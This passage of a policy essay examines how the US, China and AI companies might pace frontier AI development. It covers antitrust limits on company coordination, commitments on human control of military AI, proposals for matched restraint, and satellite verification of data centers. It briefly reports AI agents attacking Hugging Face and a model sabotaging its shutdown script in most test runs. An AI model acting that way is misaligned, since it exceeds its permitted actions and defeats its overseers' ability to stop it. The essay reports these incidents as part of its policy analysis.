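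In the same essay, published in November, Amodei offers no pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He now wants a law that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. He also warns against relying on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

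### Why companies announce rather than agree

Companies can make announcements quickly, word them as they choose, and withdraw them later. Amodei argued in September that legislation takes time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Anthropic had likewise called for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinated pacing.

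The main legal obstacle to an agreed slowdown is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. AI companies that agreed to develop or release products more slowly would risk a case under it. A company that slows down on its own does not break Section 1, even if others see its announcement and then slow down too. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior does not by itself prove an agreement, though it can be evidence of one.

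An agreement among AI companies could violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Courts are usually more lenient toward joint technical standards, whose effects they weigh case by case. A shared testing standard would therefore carry much less legal risk than a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

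Antitrust law also makes it risky for a company to follow Schelling's advice that the side going first explain what it would count as reciprocation. A company that publicly offers to slow down if its competitors do may be inviting them to collude, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against the invitation even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after the company used a call with investors to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. Anthropic's published conditions on delay carry less legal risk, since they concern safety and contain no request to competitors.

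Companies have more freedom when they ask the government to act. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability, which would cover requests like the one in the July letter. Congress could also exempt agreements on pacing from antitrust law.

Antitrust law may partly explain why companies matched one another on admitting evaluators but not on pausing, because admitting evaluators does not limit what a company sells or how fast it works. But it can't be the whole reason, since any company was free to slow down alone and none announced that it would do so for the sake of pacing. The simpler explanation is that admitting evaluators is a small burden, while slowing down might be a large one.

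### Competitors abroad

A pledge by an American company binds only that company, usually only through its reputation, and has even less influence on Chinese developers, who answer to a different government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In an essay four days later, Amodei gave Chinese companies little reason to pause. He wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead and to be combined with restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

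In 1991, Bush made his offer to Gorbachev, who could order Soviet forces to match it. Amodei had no such counterpart in China, where the government would probably have to decide on a national slowdown. The US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI later in September, but a company cannot negotiate for either of them.

Restraint by American companies could still be useful. Alberto thinks that China is far behind, and Mowshowitz thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, so the companies may be able to slow down somewhat without losing their lead. White House officials have also accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that this is true, slower progress at American companies would slow Chinese ones too. But a later promise could not undo every step abroad. When the Chinese company Moonshot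 AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, it let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and it cannot take those copies back.

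## The United States and China: spoken and parallel commitments on AI

American and Chinese leaders have made two commitments about AI and weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The second commitment is much broader, but only the first appears in both governments' written accounts. Neither government has agreed to develop AI more slowly.

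### Humans and the nuclear decision

In a joint paper for a 2022 conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's members, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of their decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

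American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the same month for their governments' first talks on AI. At a summit in San Francisco the previous November, Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the talks, according to Fudan University. Washington treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

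On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. China matched the earlier declarations about six months after the American invitation. Russia was not part of the Lima statement.

China gave up very little by matching the commitment, since no government has said that it wants a machine to make this decision. The Lima sentence is also narrower than the 2022 American policy, which promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. A computer that wrongly reports incoming missiles could still mislead a leader who keeps full control of the launch order.

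The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump returned to office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the American side had staffed the talks, and describes the Lima sentence as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries reached before agreeing to try again.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The Trump administration had little interest in resuming the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI.

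After the visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but the White House had not confirmed the dialogue, according to a news report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Neither Trump nor the Chinese government had announced any rules.

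Xi came to Washington on September 24. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, by the Chinese account, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology. The White House published its own list of results late the next evening. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the list included a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

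The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington would have needed a quick way to explain the incident to Beijing. But Berkowitz notes that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A government also can't warn the other about an accident until the company responsible reports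 it.

On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on China for the administration, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the dialogue to go further. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

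Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's department was working on it while he was preparing the dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

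### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said on CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

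These are two different rules. The first covers any military decision, including a drone's choice of a single target, while the second covers that choice only if the strike counts as a major action. Later in the interview Bessent gave a third version, that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. Under that version, a commander could approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the administration has not explained whether approving an operation is enough or whether a person must confirm each strike.

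The Chinese account is more general. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His words were close to those he had used in Washington in September. The article includes no remarks from him about military decisions. It does not contradict Bessent, but it does not mention an agreement between the two leaders on a rule for their armed forces.

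According to the American broadcaster VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding on military AI. The leaders could have put it in writing, since Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that day saying that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published nearly the same text. The declaration does not mention AI or repeat the Lima commitment on human control of nuclear use. Russia's presence may explain why AI is missing, since the understanding was between two countries. It explains the absence of the Lima commitment less well, because Russia is also a nuclear power.

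### How this differs from 1991

In both the 1991 initiatives and the Shenzhen understanding, the leaders dealt with each other directly and quickly, and they did not need a treaty, a legislative vote or inspectors. But in 1991 the order taking American bombers off alert came the day after Bush's speech, whereas neither government has announced a comparable order since Shenzhen. No weapon has left service and no training run has stopped, so neither side has any reductions to count.

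The table applies the four questions to the three commitments that have some content.

| | Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Incident channel, September 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the other side does not match | Almost none | Small, though a warning may reveal a weakness | Small now, larger if machines let armies act much faster |
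| What the other side can see | Almost nothing | The warnings it receives, but not the incidents left unreported | Almost nothing |
| Time needed to reverse | As long as a change of procedure or software takes | None: a government can simply stay silent | As long as a change of procedure or software takes |
| What the governments wrote down | The same commitment in both accounts | A White House list of results, without a definition of an incident | Nothing about military decisions |

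The Shenzhen understanding is the only one of the three that might become hard to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will rely on whatever AI recommends. The American military also plans to expand its use of AI and drones, and on September 30 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to do this.

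A person who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision, but may not really be making it. Satellites cannot show how long an officer took to think, so an outsider would need access to the people and their instructions, as with Soviet germ research. Neither government has offered that access.

### Neither government will slow down

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said people had to watch it. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. On November 20 he spoke of "joint guardrails" and added that "whoever wins SI wins". The same day, Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead".

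Xi has called for human control of AI but not for slower development. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said in May that the two countries should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". Beijing objects to the American chip rules, which are currently the clearest attempt by either government to slow AI down. These rules are not restraint, because they are meant to slow China. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks support that reading.

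If Trump means that the winner takes everything, he has almost no reason to go first. Suppose the loss from losing the race, *c*, is twenty times the gain from a mutual slowdown, *b*. The first mover's condition, *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*), then requires a probability of matching above 20/21, or about 95 percent. But the loss is that large only if a pause would lose the race. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By their own account, the United States should be able to pause briefly without losing.

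Bessent answers that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend the country against Chinese models, which he blames for every AI-based attack. But American AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and a slowdown at OpenAI might have made it less likely.

### A first step or a substitute

Between May and November the two governments made some progress, moving from a general conversation to an incident channel and then to a reported rule for their armed forces. Starting small suits both sides. The Tsinghua scholar calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommends narrow measures such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a shared vocabulary. Osgood's graduated steps also began small.

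But Osgood's steps grow riskier as each side responds, and these commitments have not. The commitment on human control widened from nuclear weapons to all major military actions, but its form weakened from a sentence in both governments' accounts to a remark in an American television interview. Widening it further would not slow AI development, because an army can keep a human in every decision while its country's companies build stronger models as fast as they can.

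The sentence about nuclear war that the leaders reaffirmed in Shenzhen has a mixed record as a first step. Reagan and Gorbachev adopted it in November 1985 and signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles two years later. The five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. What followed depended on whether the governments wanted to go further, and no one could tell that from the sentence alone.

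For now, the statements look like a modest first step toward preventing accidents and a substitute for any decision about the pace of AI development. The exchange on testing that Bessent described is the part most likely to lead to such a decision, because two governments that share methods for finding dangerous abilities in a model could later agree on which results should delay its release. Bessent said only that he expected the exchange to happen.

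Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by November 28 neither government had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, but the administration has not taken up the idea.

Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit, which Trump will host at his golf resort in Doral, near Miami, on December 14 and 15 (Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami*, 2026). As of December 3, no plans for an AI agreement at the meeting had become public. Trade may take up much of the time because the two countries' tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in Shenzhen that both sides might prefer to start with something easy, and that farm trade was easier than AI or chips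 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

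## Proposals for matched restraint on frontier AI between states

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development, so proposals for restraint come from researchers and commentators. Some writers would delay the most dangerous training runs, while others would not limit training but would have each country promise not to attack or dominate the other. Opponents of any AI arms control want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can.

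A limited search found no author who applies the 1991 initiatives or Osgood's GRIT to frontier AI, though several come close. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay on Henry Kissinger's website, recalls that each Cold War superpower learned to limit itself and found ways to persuade its rival to do the same. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) considers reciprocal risk reduction a pragmatic starting point for great powers. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) draw practical advice from Gorbachev's test halt, the 1991 initiatives and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. They think the time may already be right for new unilateral steps on space and biological weapons.

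Other comparisons with nuclear history concern formal agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the Nonproliferation Treaty and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times objected to Amodei's pacing plan on similar grounds.

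### A rough deal first

*The Scramble*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to the speed of the 1991 initiatives, although its model is the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy handled that crisis in thirteen days with about fifteen advisers, whereas the Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. *The Scramble* predicts that a president who becomes alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will have only weeks to act. The government would spend two to four of those weeks reaching an interim deal with China, which would give the two countries about three months to work on a durable agreement and the tools to verify it.

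The interim deal would put strict requirements on data centers above a certain size, to delay the training of any model capable of recursive self-improvement, but it would not stop AI development. The leading American companies would sign a "Pacing Charter" listing what they will not do and how they will prove it to one another and to the government. Signing would be voluntary, though the government could reward companies that signed and pressure those that refused.

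The post does not specify what China would do under the deal. It leaves the terms of an agreement, and what would make Beijing trust one, as questions for the president's advisers. This is a large gap, whereas Bush's 1991 speech publicly set out which weapons he was giving up and which he wanted Gorbachev to give up.

The author argues that even a hasty deal could be monitored for cheating, because only a few data centers could train such a model and the government could watch them with methods it already trusts, such as spies, satellites and inspections. A president in a crisis would not rely on new verification technology anyway. By the author's count, fewer than a hundred people now work seriously on monitoring frontier AI, and that number could grow a hundredfold or more once a government took up the problem. The deal would also last only three months, which limits how much a cheat could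 gain.

The post is weaker on how the deal would end. It raises but does not answer the questions of who would approve a restart and how to keep that decision away from people who would profit from resuming or from never resuming. By contrast, the law that imposed the American nuclear test moratorium of 1992 included a condition for resuming tests.

The United States could prepare its September 1991 initiative quickly because it had already carried out a long review of its nuclear war plan. No comparable review of AI development is publicly known.

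### Promises not to attack or dominate

Other proposals address the fear that a country about to lose the race will start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that fear and try to use it for deterrence. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which would deter it from trying.

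In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He argues that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence services could not tell either government when to strike because no clear threshold marks the moment of danger. Under his proposal, the United States would make non-preemption its official doctrine, be open about its posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others.

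Mazarr's proposed bargain would restrain sabotage and war but not AI development, so both countries could keep every term of it while racing to superintelligence. He wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind. Most of the effort he proposes would go into resilience, which includes stronger cyberdefense and hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure.

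Mazarr thinks a promise not to preempt is safe enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that neither side faces a single moment when it must strike or lose. *The Scramble* predicts that recursive self-improvement will be something like that moment. If so, the promise would come under the most strain when it mattered. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusion, and that what leaders believe about the race matters as much as the facts.

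Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make a related promise believable, that it would not threaten another country's survival even if it had AI that let it do so easily. They call such a threat "trampling" and refraining from it "restraint". They set aside the separate option of not building superintelligence. They reject the complaint that restraint is a favor to adversaries, because their aim is to make a preventive war against the United States less likely.

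Two problems weaken such a promise. One is the power shift problem. A government that intended to dominate its rivals could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word, because the prize would be far bigger than the damage to its reputation. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. The other is the type shift problem, which is that governments change. In 2004 Russia disowned pledges that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had made, and a rival today would have to trust American presidents who have not been elected yet.

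Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that require a sacrifice or remove the option altogether. They list measures ranging from diplomacy and rules on how models treat other countries' sovereignty to speculative devices such as automatic degradation. They admit that none of these would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it.

But a real rival would be less certain. It may doubt that AI can give anyone that much power, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that Washington would abuse it. It may also expect to catch up within a few years. A modest measure could then be enough to keep it from becoming so afraid that it starts a war. This is a good answer, although it works best while the danger still looks remote.

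A promise of this kind could also prepare the way for a slowdown. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their internal models have become. Each would learn from the exchange whether the other was close to something catastrophic, and it would lay a foundation for later inspections. But a list of data centers could also be used to choose targets, and Mazarr advises hiding some of the same infrastructure. A government that feared sabotage would be unlikely to share the list, so the promise not to attack would have to come first.

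### How fast a halted leader loses its lead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants much more than promises and does not think restraint by one country would be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

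One proposal is for the United States and China to lead an agreement that would stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models on the scale of some already in public use. The countries in the agreement would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, find existing AI chips, track new ones, and check what their owners use them for.

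The institute acknowledges that the agreement would give up useful AI, cede the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and cost industry money, and that the political will for it does not exist. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which they say many experts accept, would justify these drawbacks. Readers who think the risk is much smaller will not find this trade worthwhile.

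Their six-month figure is the more useful one for a unilateral step, but it may be too low. *The Scramble* also puts China about six months behind, but guesses that it would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped, because a follower has less and less to learn from a leader that has halted.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts this into a model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind, a gap of about 0.058. Each month it gains

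own research + 0.106 × the remaining gap.

The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, which at the start makes up 81 percent of the follower's progress. At its starting pace, the follower would close the gap in less than eight months. It needs 12 because the second term shrinks with the gap, even though the follower's own research keeps speeding up. In the month-by-month calculation, the leader loses its lead fastest early in a halt. The follower closes about an eighth of the gap in the first month and about a third in the first three.

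These figures are weak evidence. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, and fitted the model to it. Nobody has measured how fast a follower catches a leader that has stopped. MIRI's objection applies mainly to an open-ended American halt, though, because on either estimate a halt of a few weeks would leave most of the lead in place.

In Gan's model, both countries gain from a mutual halt, because each faces a lower risk of catastrophe and neither loses ground. But their stocks of chips double every six months during the pause. By the end of the second year, a follower that secretly resumed could reach the frozen frontier in under six months instead of 12, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. Each side then needs more monitoring to feel safe, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In his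 main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

The exact months depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, but the mechanism is plausible. It has no close equivalent in 1991, because neither side's ability to rebuild artillery shells was doubling twice a year. It is a problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, in which the United States and China would stop AI development at the level of the best human experts in 2035 and restart only in 2040.

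Some unilateral steps do not slow the leader. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recommend sharing methods of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States did so because it did not want anyone stealing Soviet warheads. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence either, so the sharer benefits even if it gets nothing back. For the first mover, *c* is therefore close to zero and may be negative. However, a method for making a model do what its owner wants also makes the model a better weapon.

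### Whether China would keep its word

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all such cooperation. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they say that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would hold American firms to an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms ignored it. They add that China is behind in the strongest models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent, and to develop its own AI as quickly as possible.

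The secret Soviet biological weapons program is a good precedent for their fear. But legal asymmetry is a stronger argument against a treaty than against matched announcements. A president can declare a halt of a few weeks without taking on a treaty obligation to China. If he learns that Beijing is cheating, he can end the halt that day, and American companies would have lost a few weeks.

Dodge and Hochberg also write that the other parties to the Versailles Treaty knew Germany was violating it but lacked the will to enforce it. Enforcement meant risking war with a rearming Germany, whereas the United States would only have to resume training to answer cheating on a matched pause, which its companies would be eager to do.

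Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI offers nothing to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign and no inspector would see a difference. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which governments can locate. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of keeping chips from China also requires tracking where chips go. But a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing, so their argument still partly holds. According to a note in their paper, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.

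Observers disagree about whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warn that American talk of a race could start one. The lack of public signs is fair evidence about Chinese policy, but it does little to rule out a secret program. Moving fast is also dangerous in itself, and the case for denial does not remove that danger. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and say that the technology is starting to protect itself. Reaching superintelligence before China would not help with that problem.

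### An illustrative sequence

The following example shows how the method of 1991 might work for AI. None of the writers above has proposed it. It assumes that both governments have become worried enough to want a slowdown, because in none of the earlier cases did an announcement persuade an unwilling rival.

| When | Washington | Beijing, if it matches |
|---|---|---|
| A week before | Sends Beijing the full text in private | Asks what the terms mean |
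| Day 1 | Renounces sabotage of Chinese AI projects; shares alignment methods; for 30 days, bars any training run larger than the biggest one an American company has finished, and publishes that run's size | Nothing yet |
| By day 30 | Extends the limit to day 120; for the same period, lets Chinese companies rent advanced chips remotely again | Renounces sabotage; bars any run larger than its own companies' biggest, and publishes that size |
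| By day 60 | Gives Beijing a list of its largest AI data centers and invites Chinese experts to visit one | Does the same |
| Day 120 | Renews for 90 days or lets the limit lapse | Does the same |

The private notice is a change from 1991, when Gorbachev learned of Bush's plan only on the morning of the announcement. Bidgood and Revill recommend such notice because rivals tend to dismiss a surprise offer as propaganda. They also advise stating the scope exactly, which is why each side publishes a number.

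Each country's limit is its own largest run, so the American lead stays roughly where it is. Beijing would dislike that, but a common limit at the American level would hardly constrain Chinese companies and would let them catch up while keeping their promise. The remote chip access, which the Commerce Department restricted in November, is meant to compensate China for its lower limit. Bush and Gorbachev also exchanged different kinds of concessions. Washington could withdraw rented access quickly, which it could not do with chips it had sold.

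If Beijing did nothing, the United States would have lost a month, which is about an eighth of the gap in Gan's model and, by MIRI's estimate, about a sixth of the time China needs to catch up. But a step that gives up so little and is so easy to undo also proves little. Bidgood and Revill advise a state that wants a response to take a step that requires a significant sacrifice and is hard to reverse, and to take it when both sides are at similar stages of modernization. The first step here meets none of these conditions. Osgood would have accepted a small first step and made the later ones bigger, as this sequence does by adding site visits.

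The comparison with 1991 is weakest on who owns what is being given up. Bush gave up government weapons that had lost much of their use, whereas AI companies own their training runs and want them. The president would need the companies' consent, perhaps through something like the Pacing Charter, or the legal power to stop the runs. A government order would also spare the companies the antitrust risk of agreeing among themselves.

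Four things would end the sequence. The limits lapse on their stated dates unless both governments renew them, so either can leave without accusing the other. If one side suspects a larger run, it asks through the incident channel that the two governments announced in September. If it gets no convincing answer within a week, it may resume after saying so publicly. Either side may also resume if a developer in a third country comes close to the frontier, as France's tests weakened the nuclear testing halt of 1958 to 1961. The arrangement also ends after a year unless regular inspections have begun by then, because as chip stockpiles grow, a secret restart becomes faster and an unverified promise is worth less.

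## What outsiders could see of an AI pause, and how fast it could be undone

A government that wanted to slow frontier AI could pledge to bar training runs above some amount of compute, stop AI systems from doing AI research largely by themselves, hold back new models from release, or halt the growth of data centers. Its rival would have to judge whether it was keeping the pledge from satellite pictures, sales records, published models and spies. Those sources reveal a good deal about buildings but very little about what the computers inside them are doing.

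### Finding the data centers

Large data centers are hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power, draws 700 watts. Scher and colleagues point out that a site with hundreds of thousands of these chips uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines visible even in public satellite images. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), infrared satellites can also help, because a working data center stays at nearly the same temperature day and night.

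*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before outsiders can no longer spot it. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

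Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding data centers.

Public counts of AI chips are far from complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to locate sites holding about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent. It looked only for big sites, so the other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden. Using sales and company records, Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips have no traceable owner. They think a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult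 to conceal, but cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000.

Whether a site of that size matters depends on where a pledge sets the limit. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose that each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half of an H100's peak. The time a site needs to reach the limit is then

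limit / (number of chips × 5 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, about 1 megawatt | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 chips, about 10 megawatts | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 chips, about 100 megawatts | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

A rival could use satellites to check fairly well that nobody was breaking the highest limit at a secret site, since breaking it within a year would take more than 60,000 chips. It could not check the lowest limit, which is the one MIRI wants, because a site too small for satellites to recognize could break it in less than a month. A company could also spread one large run over several small sites, and researchers at the leading AI companies keep publishing better ways to do this.

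Sales records help Washington more than Beijing. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the most advanced lithography machines. All these companies are in the United States or in places that work closely with it. Beijing has to rely more on American permits, company reports and newspapers, which are plentiful.

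Smuggled chips leave no such trail. Sales records also don't cover the Chinese-made Huawei chips that DeepSeek is adopting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, so even a perfect count of data centers in China would miss some of the computing power they use.

### What the chips are doing

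Known sites are a harder problem, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Satellite pictures probably can't even distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a data center's power draw may show whether it is developing AI or running finished models. But somebody has to measure the power draw on site or get the figures from the electricity company, which a rival could do only through spies.

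To outsiders, a company that had stopped its largest training run and switched the chips to serving customers would look much like one that was still training. Outsiders had similar trouble telling whether Soviet germ laboratories were doing weapons work.

A blunter pledge would be to switch off a named data center altogether. A rival could check this with infrared satellites, because an idle building is cooler than a working one. No company would make this pledge lightly, since it would lose its customers' business at that site, and it might move the chips elsewhere.

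A halt to automated AI research would be the hardest to see. AI agents that write and test research code run on the same chips as agents that write code for customers, and many experiments need few chips. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI notes that so few people can advance the frontier that a government might reveal a secret program by hiring them. Hiring would reveal less as AI systems take over more of their work, leaving outsiders to rely on spies, whistleblowers and whatever the companies choose to disclose. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors into classified research programs, which would leave outsiders suspicious even if there were no secret AI work.

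### Released models

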